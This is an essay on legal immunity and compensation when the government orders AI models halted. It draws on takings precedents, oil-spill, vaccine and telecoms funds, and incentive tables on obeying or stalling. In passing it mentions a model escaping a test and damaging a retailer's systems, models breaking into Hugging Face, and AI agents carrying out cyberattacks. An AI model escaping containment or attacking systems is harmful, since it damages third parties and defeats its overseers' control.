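A partial solution is to backdate the protection. If a developer stops on Monday and an order about the same danger arrives on Thursday, the statute could treat the order as having been in force since Monday. This would not help a developer that fixes the problem so quickly that no order follows. Congress could let an official certify that an order would otherwise have been necessary, but that would invite collusion. Contracts are a safer way to cover purely voluntary stops, since a developer can reserve the right to pause a model for safety reasons.

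### If the developer's own negligence led to the order

The argument for denying protection in case (a) is that customers did nothing wrong and the developer could have prevented the halt. In the 45-day example, immunity would spare a grossly negligent developer the $5 billion it could owe a hundred large customers for lost profits.

The argument for protecting a careless developer anyway is that once the order arrives, the developer can't undo its carelessness and can decide only how fast to stop. Without protection, it may owe its customers $5 billion if it obeys, whereas ignoring the order for all 45 days would keep their service running and carry a maximum penalty of $900 million under the AI Kill Switch Act.

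Few executives would openly defy an order on that basis, particularly if they risked prison under the FRONTIER Act. More likely, the developer's lawyers would spend a day or two disputing which versions of the model the order covered. Even a fairly careful company might hesitate, because it would not know whether a court would later call its conduct grossly negligent.

Some evidence suggests that firms worry about such suits even when the risk is small. Marine Link notes that no reported case has held an oil-spill responder liable for damage from the response, yet the threat of litigation causes concern and legal expense. This does not show that any responder was slow to act.

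Congress could raise the penalties instead of granting immunity. In this example, a fine above about $111 million a day would make defying the order more expensive than obeying it. But the fine would have to rise with the number of customers, and it would not deter a developer from arguing in good faith about the order's scope.

Another option is to follow the oil-spill provision and protect everyone except the responsible party. A cloud provider that stopped a dangerous model would be immune, but the developer that built it would not. This would work if the cloud provider could stop the model alone, but the developer usually controls the shutdown, so the only unprotected firm would be the one that had to act first.

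The case for protecting the act of stopping is stronger. A grossly careless developer is more likely than a careful one to have a model that really is dangerous, so the government has the most to lose if that developer hesitates. But the protection should not cover what the developer did before the order.

### Separating the halt from the earlier fault

A court can ask what the claimant would have lost if the developer had been just as careless but nobody had halted the model. The claimant can still sue for that amount, and the immunity covers only the additional loss caused by the halt.

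Suppose a developer's model escapes from a test on Monday and damages an online retailer's systems. Repairs cost $2 million and keep the retailer's site closed from Monday to Friday, losing it $1 million a day in profits. On Wednesday the government halts the model for 45 days. The site cannot run without that model, so it stays closed until the halt ends.

| Loss | Amount | Would it have happened without the halt? | Claim |
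|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | $2M | Yes | Survives |
| Profits on Monday and Tuesday | $2M | Yes, since the halt had not begun | Survives |
| Profits from Wednesday to Friday | $3M | Yes, since the site was still under repair | Survives |
| Profits over the remaining 42 days | $42M | No | Barred |

If the retailer proves negligence, it can recover $7 million. It might claim more by arguing that any responsible developer would have withdrawn the model for two weeks to fix the flaw, even without an order. The retailer should have to prove this, because otherwise every customer would make the same argument and the developer would again face a long dispute over fault.

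The litigation over Deepwater Horizon shows that courts can draw such a line in very large cases. Six offshore businesses sued BP under the Oil Pollution Act for losses from the drilling halt. Judge Carl Barbier accepted that the halt would not have happened without BP's spill. But he dismissed the claims in March 2016, holding that the losses did not result from that spill because the government had imposed the halt to prevent future spills from other wells. Lawyers for the businesses said the ruling would affect thousands of similar claims worth billions of dollars (Insurance Journal, 2016).

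Barbier had already found BP grossly negligent and 67% to blame for the disaster, which exposed it to as much as $18 billion (JURIST, *Federal judge finds BP bears majority of responsibility for Deepwater Horizon disaster*, 2014). So BP's gross negligence did not make it liable for the halt, though it remained just as liable for the spill. One of BP's settlements made the same distinction. Businesses that joined it gave up most of their claims over the spill but kept any claim for "Moratoria Losses", defined as losses from federal regulatory action directed at the offshore oil industry after 28 May 2010.

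Barbier's reasoning would apply best to an order that stopped the whole AI industry. One of the six businesses, Black Elk, had to keep paying its share of the daily rate for a rig that could not drill. If the government had paused all advanced training after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic would similarly have faced enormous computing bills while its machines sat idle. On Barbier's reasoning, it could not have recovered that money from OpenAI.

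His reasoning helps a developer much less against its own customers, because an order to halt its own model is meant to contain a danger the developer created. Barbier distinguished a case in which the Coast Guard had closed part of a river to help clean up the defendant's own spill, and the judge had refused to dismiss a concrete company's claim for lost business before trial. Fourteen businesses that had to evacuate after a gas leak did lose under the same Act, but on the ground that the gas had not damaged any property. BP's opponents appealed Barbier's decision, according to Mondaq's *Responsible Party Under OPA Not Responsible for Damages*. If Congress wants this distinction to apply to AI developers and their customers, it will have to write it into the statute.

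The drawback of this compromise is that a customer whose only loss is the missing service gets nothing for its lost profits, even if the developer was grossly negligent. The developer remains accountable to the people its model harmed and to public authorities. For example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters, and a later halt order would not affect that suit. But customers would lose the claim that contract law now gives them against a developer at fault, and Congress would have to make the developer pay another way, such as by contributing to a compensation fund.

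### A model clause

The following draft combines the required-act test with the rule that separates the two losses.

No firm or individual should be liable in damages for financial loss caused by anyone's compliance with a halt order, meaning a statute, regulation or written official direction that a reasonable recipient would treat as binding. This protection should cover throttling, suspending or shutting down an AI model or its training, but only to the extent that the order required it or no narrower step was workable at the time. If a court holds the order invalid, the protection should continue until the defendant learns of the ruling and has had a reasonable time to restore service. If a defendant takes such a step and a halt order over the same danger follows within seven days, the protection should apply as if the order had been in force from the start. It should not bar claims for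 loss that the claimant would have suffered without the halt, loss from a false or misleading statement, fees paid for undelivered service, or anything the defendant expressly promised to provide in a halt. The defendant should have to prove that the protection applies, and the claimant should have to prove any of these exceptions.

- "Liable in damages" leaves debts alone, so the developer in the 45-day example would still owe $370 million for computing capacity.
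- "Financial loss" leaves out physical injury. The stroke patient could sue, and a developer with no time to arrange a transfer would have to rely on the ordinary argument that the order gave it no choice.
- "By that person or anyone else" protects a cloud platform or software company that received no order but lost its supply.
- "Throttling, suspending or shutting down" follows the description of the AI Kill Switch Act in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Without the word "throttling", a firm that only slowed its service might have less protection than one that switched it off.
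- "No narrower step was workable at the time" covers what Anthropic did on the first evening. A firm has to restore service to other users once it has a practical way to tell them apart.
- "A reasonable recipient would treat as binding" covers an official letter that later turns out to be unenforceable, including one that section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act would invalidate. It excludes a request that the firm knows it can refuse.
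- "Within seven days" gives officials time to write an order after a developer has already stopped. A much longer period would let a developer stop for commercial reasons and then look for an order to justify it.
- "Would have suffered without the halt" preserves the retailer's $7 million claim.
- "A false or misleading statement" lets investors sue the developer that lied about its biological-weapons tests, for the whole fall in the share price. It also lets customers sue a developer that faked a safety report to provoke an order.
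- "Fees paid for undelivered service" means that a developer cannot keep a customer's money for the weeks when the model was off.
- "Anything the person expressly promised" keeps refunds, service credits and migration help enforceable. It would also settle in advance the kind of dispute over waiver that AstraZeneca still faces.
- "Must prove that it applies" puts the burden on the firm, which knows what it received and what its systems could do. For most shutdowns, a copy of the order should be enough.

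Congress could lighten the firm's burden if an agency had approved its shutdown plan in advance. Under the law on routine vaccines, a manufacturer that followed federal drug rules is presumed to have given doctors and patients proper warnings, unless a claimant shows by clear and convincing evidence that it failed to take due care (U.S. Code). A developer that followed an approved plan for moving hospitals off its service could get a similar presumption, so the hospital would have to show what the developer did wrong.

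## If customers cannot sue, who pays for the loss?

If a statute stops customers from suing, most of them will bear their own losses unless Congress creates a fund. The Constitution very probably does not require the government to compensate them or the developer it halted. Congress has sometimes chosen to pay anyway. The closest precedent is a programme that reimbursed small telecoms carriers for removing Chinese equipment, although for more than two years it had less than half the money it needed.

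### Does the government owe the developer anything?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If the army moved into a data centre and ran its own software there, it would clearly owe the owner money. A halt order is harder to classify because the developer keeps its machines and model, and loses only the right to run the model for a while.

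The main precedent on a loss like this is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close. They had to stop breaking new ore within seven days and end nearly all other work within 60. Copper mines lacked skilled workers, and officials hoped gold miners would move there, though few did. The order stayed in force until 30 June 1945. The mining companies sued, and the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the government, ruled for six of them. The government estimated it might owe $30 million to $60 million.

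The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Justice Harold Burton reasoned that the government had not occupied or used the mines and did not need the gold. He accepted that a regulation can reduce the value of property so much that it becomes a taking, but said that losing the most profitable use is not necessarily enough. He added that temporary economic restrictions in wartime are "insignificant" compared with the uncompensated loss of life and freedom in war. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented because he thought closing the mines had the same practical effect as temporarily taking them over.

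The mine owners had a better case for compensation than most halted developers would have. Governments have long stopped dangerous uses of property without paying, and officials halt a model because they think it is dangerous. Nobody thought the owners' gold was. The order also closed the mines for more than two and a half years. A gold mine has few other uses, while a developer can usually run other models on the same machines.

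A developer could reply that Burton relied heavily on the war. In peacetime, courts usually weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): how much the owner lost, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and what kind of action the government took. These factors do not help the developer much. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that even a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 could also read about the June shutdown in the prospectus.

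The developer's claim for compensation would be much stronger if officials used the halted model themselves while barring everyone else from using it. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld compensation for the owner of a mine that the government had seized and operated during a labour dispute.

### What if the order was unlawful?

Landlords have recently done better than the gold miners. In September 2020 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned evictions for unpaid rent across the country, and versions of the ban lasted for nearly a year. In August 2021 the Supreme Court let a ruling against the ban take effect, because the challengers were "virtually certain to succeed" in showing that the CDC had exceeded its powers. Other landlords had sued the government that July for the rent they had lost.

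The government mainly argued that it could not owe anything for the order because the CDC had no authority to issue it. A trial judge agreed, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected the argument by two votes to one in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024). Judge Sharon Prost wrote that an official's act can be "authorized" for a takings claim even if it is unlawful. It is normally enough that the official was acting within the general scope of the job and trying in good faith to carry out an act of Congress.

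The court also held that the landlords had described a physical taking, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Darby Development Co. v. United States*. The ban made them keep occupants they had a legal right to remove. In dissent, Judge Timothy Dyk warned that the government could owe more than $50 billion.

The ruling has survived so far. *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025) reports that the full appeals court voted 7–3 against rehearing the case and that the government let its deadline for going to the Supreme Court pass on 3 November 2025. The court decided only that the landlords' complaint could proceed, and the case was due to return to the trial court. Poist, writing for a landlords' association, overstates the decision when he says the court held that the ban was an illegal taking. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Won’t Be Taking on This Takings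 Case* notes that the Supreme Court declined to hear a similar claim against Los Angeles, which leaves landlords uncertain about the general rule.

A halted developer could use only part of *Darby*. It could not claim a physical taking, because the order would not make it let anyone occupy its data centre. But if it had another valid takings claim, the government could not defeat that claim simply by arguing that its own order was illegal.

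The FRONTIER Act could take away even that claim for compensation. The *Darby* rule does not apply where Congress has clearly shown that it wanted to prevent the official's act, and section 8(l) of the bill could count as showing that. If a developer obeyed another letter like Lutnick's, the government could argue that Congress had forbidden such letters and that the developer therefore had no claim.

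### Does the government owe the customers anything?

Customers have an even weaker claim than the developer. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc. v. United States* (1923). In 1917 Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company below the market price. Its lawyers said it was due 18,000 tons, had already resold all of it, and lost $990,000 when the deal collapsed. Before Allegheny delivered anything, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for 1918, told it not to honour Omnia's contract, and threatened to take over the whole plant if it tried.

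The Court agreed that a contract is property but held that the government had taken only the steel. Justice George Sutherland pointed out that if Allegheny had refused to deliver, the government would have enforced the requisition law, not Omnia's contract. Officials had ended the contract without acquiring it, and "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things". Sutherland also worried that under the opposite rule, the government would have owed money on an "appalling number" of contracts, because it had taken over railways, shipyards and telephone lines during the war.

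An AI customer would be in Omnia's position but with an even weaker claim, since a government that halts a model does not receive the service the customer expected.

Customers can win a takings claim if the government takes over their side of the contract. In a 1924 case about an unfinished ship, the U.S. Supreme Court found a taking because officials had put themselves in the buyer's place and kept the benefit of the buyer's payments, plans and materials. Something similar could happen if a bank had reserved computing capacity, prepaid at a discount, and the government took over the reservation for its own work, but an ordinary halt order would not take over a customer's contract.

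### Can Congress cancel a customer's claim against the developer?

Omnia wanted money from the government. Compliance immunity would also stop a customer from suing the developer for money, and the customer might argue that Congress had unconstitutionally taken away this claim. Judge Hartz rejected that argument in *Dressen*, the vaccine-trial case, because the government had kept nothing for itself. Two older Supreme Court decisions support him, but the claimants in both got something in return for the right they lost.

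The engineering company in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) had sued Iran in an American court for about $3.4 million it was owed for studying sites for a nuclear power plant. The agreement that freed the American hostages required the United States to end such suits. President Reagan suspended the suits, and the companies had to take their claims to a new international tribunal in The Hague. Iran set aside $1 billion to pay the tribunal's awards.

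The Supreme Court allowed the suspension, partly because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle claims against foreign countries. It stressed that the tribunal could give the companies real relief. The Court held that it was too early to decide whether the suspension was a taking, and that the company could sue the government later if the tribunal left it with a loss.

In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the Price-Anderson Act's $560 million limit on total liability for a nuclear accident. People living near two planned power stations in the Carolinas had argued that the limit could leave victims of a large accident without full compensation. The Court thought the Act gave victims of a serious accident a fair substitute for an ordinary lawsuit, because they would not have to prove that anyone was at fault, a fund would be available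 to pay them, and Congress had promised to take further action if the damage exceeded the limit. The Court also doubted whether the Constitution required any substitute.

A halt statute that gave customers no compensation would therefore be harder to defend in court than either of these laws, though a court would probably still uphold it. Judges give Congress wide freedom over economic rules, and most of the claims the statute would cancel are weak. A customer who signed a contract after the statute passed would also have bought the service on those terms. A compensation fund would make the statute easier to defend, particularly for contracts signed before it passed.

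### What happened to students who wanted refunds

Several states tried to cancel contract claims retroactively, and the results show why timing matters. When universities closed their campuses in spring 2020 because of COVID-19 and moved classes online, students sued for part of their tuition and for fees covering services such as transport, health care and sport. Holland & Knight (2023) counted hundreds of institutions facing such litigation. Like the customers of a halted AI company, the students had paid for a service that the supplier stopped providing in an emergency.

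Florida gave its universities immunity in 2021. The legislature explains in Florida Statutes' *Immunity for educational institutions for actions related to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) that they "had little choice but to close". But Judge Cathy Seibel, a federal judge in New York, held that applying the immunity to claims that already existed would violate due process, according to SDNY Blog. She was hearing a case that students had filed against the University of Tampa in May 2020, more than a year before the law passed. In *Ferretti v. Nova Southeastern University, Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida also refused in 2022 to use the new law to end a suit.

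Public universities in Florida had another defence, sovereign immunity, which generally protects government bodies from being sued. In July 2025 the Florida Supreme Court held by five votes to two that this immunity does not apply to a breach of contract, and allowed a suit over fees at the University of Florida to go ahead, according to WUSF (2025). The decision did not concern the 2021 law.

Indiana chose a milder rule that stopped students from bringing class actions over the closures but let each student sue alone. Keller Mellowitz, a student at Ball State University, had already filed a class action when the law passed, as Justia's *Mellowitz v. Ball State University* recounts. The Indiana Supreme Court (2023) upheld the law, reasoning that it had not impaired his contract because Ball State still had the same obligations and he could still enforce them.

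Few students will hire a lawyer to recover a few thousand dollars, so in practice Indiana's law probably ended most claims too. A similar law would protect an AI developer much less. Small customers would give up, but a customer that had lost $50 million would sue on its own. OpenAI's standard terms also already forbid class actions.

Massachusetts also passed a retroactive law in 2023. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit upheld it in 2024 and applied it to a suit that students had filed against Boston University in 2020. Courts therefore disagree about how far a legislature can limit claims that people already have. Congress can avoid most of this dispute by passing any immunity before the next halt.

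### How existing funds raise and pay money

#### Two vaccine programmes

The PREP Act's fund pays only for serious injury or death that a covered product directly caused, according to *COVID-19*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The fund depends on Congress to appropriate the money. People had filed 14,760 claims by 1 June 2026, according to *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) from HRSA, the health agency that runs the fund. The programme had decided 8,004 of them, found 149 eligible and paid 90.

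The older Vaccine Injury Compensation Program covers routine vaccines such as those for measles and tetanus. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, which comes to $2.25 for the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Since 1988 the programme has ruled on 26,670 petitions, found about half (13,310) eligible for compensation, and paid about $5.6 billion (HRSA, 2026). KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) describes growing demands on both programmes.

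The routine programme's rules of proof matter at least as much as its steady income from the tax, which does not explain why so many more claims succeed there. The programme presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appeared within a set time, while the PREP Act's fund requires stronger medical evidence.

A halt fund could use a similar presumption. A business that showed it had a paid account when the order took effect could receive a fixed amount for each day without service. It would have to prove its actual losses only if it wanted more.

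It would also need a rule for deciding what would have happened without the order. When the Court of Claims ruled for six of the gold-mining companies, it dismissed the claims of three others because they had not shown that they could have stayed open if they had not been ordered to close. Earlier restrictions had kept them from buying new machinery. A software company that was about to close for other reasons should not receive 45 days of lost profits.

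#### The programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment

The US programme to replace network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers, is a closer match for a halt, because it pays firms for the cost of obeying the government. US officials feared that China could use the equipment for spying or sabotage. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the telecoms industry, reimburses carriers for removing and destroying the equipment and buying replacements. Congress limited the programme to carriers with no more than 10 million customers, which left out the largest companies.

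Congress first provided about $1.9 billion. Carriers asked for $5.6 billion, and in July 2022 the FCC found $4.98 billion of that eligible, according to Next TV's *FCC Is $3 Billion Short on Rip-and-Replace Funds*. The FCC could allocate only about 39.5% of each carrier's approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*. A rural carrier with $10 million of approved costs could count on $3.95 million, with no guarantee of the rest.

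Congress covered the shortfall in December 2024, more than two years after the FCC had measured it. Congress let the FCC borrow $3.08 billion from the Treasury and told it to auction a set of radio frequencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum*. Most carriers then had until 8 May 2026 to finish the work, the FCC told Congress. The auction raised $3.572 billion in June, and the FCC (2026) announced on 4 September that it had repaid the whole loan.

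So the companies that bought the frequencies covered most of the cost. The Commerce Department has nothing similar to sell after an AI halt. Borrowing first and repaying later would still work if the government had another source of income, such as a charge on AI developers. Customers of a halted model need money within weeks, and a fund that started empty could not provide it.

The programme also kept its costs predictable by paying for equipment and labour, which have invoices. A fund that covered customers' lost profits would face many more disputes, because those losses depend on what the customers would have earned.

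### Four ways to deal with the loss

In the 45-day example, if the developer is not at fault, its customer bears $53 million in losses: $50 million in lost profits and $3 million extra for a replacement model. The developer loses about $385 million, nearly all of it on idle computing capacity. The table applies four arrangements to these figures, with illustrative caps and percentages, to show how much the design matters.

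| | Leave losses where they fall | General revenue | Levy on frontier developers | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Nobody | Customers and smaller firms that built on the model | Any business customer, including one that bought through a reseller | Whoever bought a policy |
| Which losses count | None | Extra costs of switching to another model | Extra costs and half of lost profits | Here, lost profits |
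| Cap | None needed | $2M per business | $10M per business | $20M policy limit |
| What the customer receives | Nothing | $2M | $10M | $20M |
| What the customer still bears | $53M | $51M | $43M | $33M, plus its premiums |
| What the developer bears | About $385M | About $385M | About $385M, plus the levy | About $385M, unless it has its own policy |

**Leaving customers to bear their own losses** costs nothing to administer and is close to how contract law now works when the developer is not at fault. Large customers can prepare by keeping a second supplier. A company that spends $120 million a year on one model can presumably afford to test another. But a small software firm whose only product runs on the halted model may go bankrupt before the halt ends.

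The developer would have to pay its $370 million computing bill from its own funds. During the war, the Senate passed a bill to protect gold-mine owners from their creditors, but the House never acted on it. The bill would have moved part of the loss to the banks and suppliers the mines owed. Suspending computing payments would likewise move part of the developer's loss to data-centre owners and their lenders.

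**General revenue** spreads the loss across all taxpayers. Covering only the cost of switching keeps the total small and the evidence simple, as with the carriers' equipment. A hundred customers like the one in the example would receive $200 million in total. But Congress has to provide the money, possibly after the public has lost interest in the emergency. After the gold mines closed, members of Congress repeatedly introduced bills to compensate the owners, but none passed. In 1952 Congress only gave the owners more time to sue, and they lost.

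A standing appropriation, which lets an agency pay valid claims without a new vote, would avoid this problem. It should have an overall limit, with every payment reduced by the same percentage if claims exceed it. The carriers' experience suggests that firms should know about the limit in advance.

**A levy on frontier developers** would make the industry that creates the risk pay for the halts. Congress could charge each company 1% of its revenue from its most advanced models. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so it would have paid $163 million if all of that revenue had counted. At that rate, Anthropic alone would need about three years to cover the $1 billion that a hundred customers in the example would receive. The fund could borrow from the Treasury on the first day and repay the loan from the levy, as the FCC did with its auction.

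Developers would object to a careful company paying for a careless rival's halt. American nuclear law has the same feature. If an accident costs more than the operator's insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. The nuclear rule is easier to defend because the owners share one cap on liability. But AI developers might compete directly with the halted firm and gain its customers, in which case they would pay some of the compensation out of extra sales.

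A levy could also make a grossly negligent developer pay for some of the loss, even though the draft clause would shield it from its customers' claims for lost profits. After the emergency, the fund could sue the developer to recover what it had paid out. In the example it would recover $1 billion, compared with the $5 billion the developer could owe its hundred customers without immunity. One court would decide whether the developer had been grossly negligent, instead of arbitrators deciding it in a hundred separate cases. The customers would still be worse off than under present law, because each would lose the chance to recover the other $43 million.

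**Insurance** lets each business decide how much protection it wants, but the usual policies may not cover losses from a halt order. Business-interruption insurance normally requires physical damage to property, and most American courts rejected restaurants' claims over the COVID-19 closures for that reason. Cyber insurance can cover an outage at a supplier, but many policies exclude government-ordered shutdowns.

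Insurers would also be cautious because one order could affect thousands of their clients at once. They had a similar fear about terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and many stopped covering it. Congress then agreed to share the largest losses, and the government now pays 80% of an insurer's terrorism claims above a deductible. A similar promise might persuade insurers to cover losses from halt orders.

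A simpler policy would pay a fixed sum for each day that a named model is off. Suppose a customer bought cover of $250,000 a day, starting on the fourth day. The insurer would pay $10.5 million for a 45-day halt, and would need to see only the order and the date it ended. The payment would not match the customer's loss, but it would arrive quickly. This would work best if the government published its orders, so that nobody had to argue about the dates.

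### Should taxpayers compensate rich companies?

The argument for public money is strongest when a halt protects everyone and a few firms bear the cost. In a passage that the *Darby* court quoted, the Supreme Court said that the Takings Clause keeps the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public should share. If halting a model prevents an attack on the power grid, the whole country benefits but the developer and its customers bear the loss, which is unfair even if the developer is wealthy.

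A wealthy developer may also owe money to less wealthy suppliers and customers. Its suppliers borrow to build data centres, and its customers include hospitals and small firms. Compensation could help the developer keep paying them during a long halt.

The case against paying a company like Anthropic is stronger. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, and the $370 million computing bill in the example is less than half of one percent of that. Its shareholders knew the investment was risky. The developer also earns the profits from a powerful model, so taxpayers would cover its losses without sharing in its gains. The government did not have to pay the owners of the gold mines, even though they had done nothing dangerous.

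The sums could also be very large. If the government paused the whole industry for 45 days, five developers with computing bills like the one in the example would owe about $1.85 billion in total. That is almost as much as Congress first provided for all the carriers that had to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress took more than two years to fund the rest of that programme, so it cannot be counted on to quickly pay a similar sum to some of the most valuable companies in the world.

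Public money would do more good if it went to customers first, with a size limit like the one Congress set for carriers. A small developer might qualify too. Without a fairly small payment, a start-up with 40 employees and a two-year computing contract could fail during a 45-day halt, and the country would have one less company competing with the largest firms.

Congress has good reason to treat unlawful orders differently. If a court finds that officials had no legal basis for a halt, the developer has paid for the government's mistake, and its wealth is a weak reason to leave it with the loss. Congress could then reimburse the computing bill up to a fixed limit, but not lost profits. Reimbursement should depend on whether the order was lawful, because a judge can decide that. It is much harder to settle whether an order was necessary. Officials and Anthropic still disagree about the need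 for the June order, and a fund that depended on resolving such disputes might not pay anyone for years.

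## Would protection make firms obey faster or take less care?

Immunity would rarely decide whether a firm obeys a halt order, because most of the cost of obeying is lost revenue, which immunity would not replace. It would do more to reduce hesitation, especially among firms unsure whether an order covers them. The worry that immunity would make developers careless is strongest for grossly negligent developers, because their customers have the best claims under current law.

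### Obeying, defying and stalling

A developer that obeys loses its customers' fees during the halt and may have to pay damages. A developer that defies the order keeps the fees but risks penalties. If it considers only money, it will obey when:

lost fees + expected damages < expected penalties

Expected damages are the amount customers could claim multiplied by their chance of winning. Immunity removes only these damages, so it changes whether a firm obeys only when the penalties for disobeying are larger than the lost fees but smaller than the lost fees and expected damages combined.

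Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum civil penalty for a single violation would be $10 million a day, or $450 million over 45 days. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the maximum would be $20 million a day, or $900 million over the same period. In the earlier 45-day example, each customer pays $120 million a year and would lose $50 million in profits. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a court would find it grossly negligent and make it compensate customers for those lost profits. The developer owes its computing bill whether it obeys or not, so the bill doesn't affect the comparison.

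| Customers | Lost fees | Expected damages | Cost of obeying | If the penalty is $450M | If the penalty is $900M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $74M | $25M | $99M | Obeys with or without immunity | Obeys with or without immunity |
| 25 | $370M | $125M | $495M | Obeys only with immunity | Obeys with or without immunity |
| 50 | $740M | $250M | $990M | Defies with or without immunity | Obeys only with immunity |
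| 100 | $1,480M | $500M | $1,980M | Defies with or without immunity | Defies with or without immunity |

Immunity changes the choice only for a developer with 23 to 30 such customers at the lower penalty, or 46 to 60 at the higher one. These ranges shrink to almost nothing for a developer that was not at fault, since its customers would probably lose in court anyway. For a developer that is certain to lose, they widen to 7 to 30 and 14 to 60.

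For the largest developers, the fines look too small to make them obey, with or without immunity. Anthropic earned about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. If a halted model brought in a quarter of that, the company would lose more each day by obeying than either bill's maximum daily fine.

Still, firms are unlikely to defy a halt order openly, partly because their executives would risk prison. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court in Washington to enforce the order, and the court would have to act quickly, according to PolicyRisk. A judge can keep raising the fine on a company that ignores an injunction. And if the model hurt people after the order, they could show a jury that the government had warned the company in writing.

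In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models within hours under threat of criminal penalties, even though it had no immunity. This fits the view that executives worry more about prosecution than about customers' claims, but it is only one case, and the models were so new that few customers could have had large claims.

A developer is more likely to stall than to defy the order openly. For the developer with 50 customers, each extra day online brings in about $16 million in fees and avoids $5 million to $6 million in expected damages. Immunity would cut the gain from a day's delay by about a quarter. The developer would still have a reason to argue over the order's wording, particularly if it expected a court to treat an honest dispute leniently.

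Immunity might save time by simplifying the legal advice. Lawyers could tell the chief executive the same afternoon that customers cannot sue over anything the order requires. Otherwise, they may first want to check hundreds of contracts to see which ones excuse a government shutdown.

Protection could matter most to resellers. Suppose a cloud platform keeps 10% of what a customer pays for someone else's model, or about $1.5 million over 45 days. If the customer has a 10% chance of recovering $50 million in damages, the platform's expected damages are $5 million, more than three times the revenue at stake. The platform would obey an order that clearly bound it, since the fines are far larger. But if it had only heard about the order from the news, it might wait for fear of being sued.

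To obey a halt order quickly, a firm must also be able to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine a company up to $2 million a day for lacking the required shutdown capability, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If a firm is unprepared, the threat of a fine is a better way to get fast compliance than immunity, which cannot help the firm build that capability.

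### Reporting a danger and stopping early

The government often depends on the developer to discover that a model is dangerous. Reporting the danger makes a halt more likely, so the developer has to weigh the costs of a halt when deciding whether to report.

Suppose an honest report would raise the chance of a 45-day halt from 10% to 60% for the developer with 50 customers. Reporting would then cost the developer an expected $495 million without immunity and $370 million with it. Because honest reporting would still be very expensive with immunity, Congress would also need to require it and penalize firms that hide test results.

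Contract law also leaves some doubt about whether a developer that reports a danger is still excused for not performing its contracts during the halt that follows. A statute could provide that a firm never loses its protection by making an honest report. This would remove a reason for firms to stay silent, and customers would lose almost nothing, because they gain little from a rule that discourages warnings.

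Protection could discourage voluntary stopping. A developer that finds a serious flaw might leave the model online until an order arrives, just to gain immunity. The draft clause's seven-day backdating rule is meant to prevent this.

The same rule would give a developer that had already stopped a reason to tell officials promptly, since it would need an order within the week. Officials would then learn about a flaw that the developer might otherwise have fixed in private. On balance, immunity with backdating should encourage reporting, but this is a prediction from incentives, and it would fail if officials were slow to respond.

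### Would immunity make developers careless?

The moral hazard objection has three premises: liability makes firms careful, a careless firm risks losing money in a halt, and immunity reduces that loss. If all three are true, a protected developer will spend less on safety and the government will have to halt more models.

#### Liability makes firms careful

The best evidence for this premise comes from a study of doctors. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) uses an unusual rule in the US military's health system. Active-duty patients cannot sue for malpractice over care at a military hospital, but their dependents treated there can. All patients can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital.

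The economists compared active-duty patients in the two kinds of hospital and used the other patients to allow for differences between the hospitals. They also studied the military's closure of hospitals on some bases, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue. The data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018).

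Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care, measured by spending, and 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients did worse on measures such as death and readmission to hospital. They call their evidence "suggestive". According to the summary, military doctors are also more likely than other doctors to earn a salary, which may affect how many tests they order, and active-duty patients are unusually healthy.

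So liability changed how the doctors practiced, but the additional tests may not have helped anyone. The result is relevant to AI because the protected doctor still controls the quality of care, as a developer controls its safety tests. But the military rule gives immunity for the underlying harm. To copy it for AI, Congress would have to bar suits by people injured by a model, which compliance immunity would still allow.

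The same 22% cut in testing might not be safe for AI developers. Hospitals treat enough patients for researchers to notice a rise in deaths, but disasters caused by AI models might be so rare that nobody would see the effect of weaker testing until one happened.

Economists have also studied the Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for nuclear accidents. In *Capping Environmental Liability*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes explain that a cap weakens care in two ways. The operator has too little reason to prevent an accident, and once the damage passes the cap, liability gives it no reason to stop the accident from getting worse. They estimated that the cap was worth about $13.3 million per reactor per year to US operators before Congress raised it in 1988, and $2.3 million afterward, correcting an earlier estimate of $60 million and $21 million. They did not measure the cap's effect on safety.

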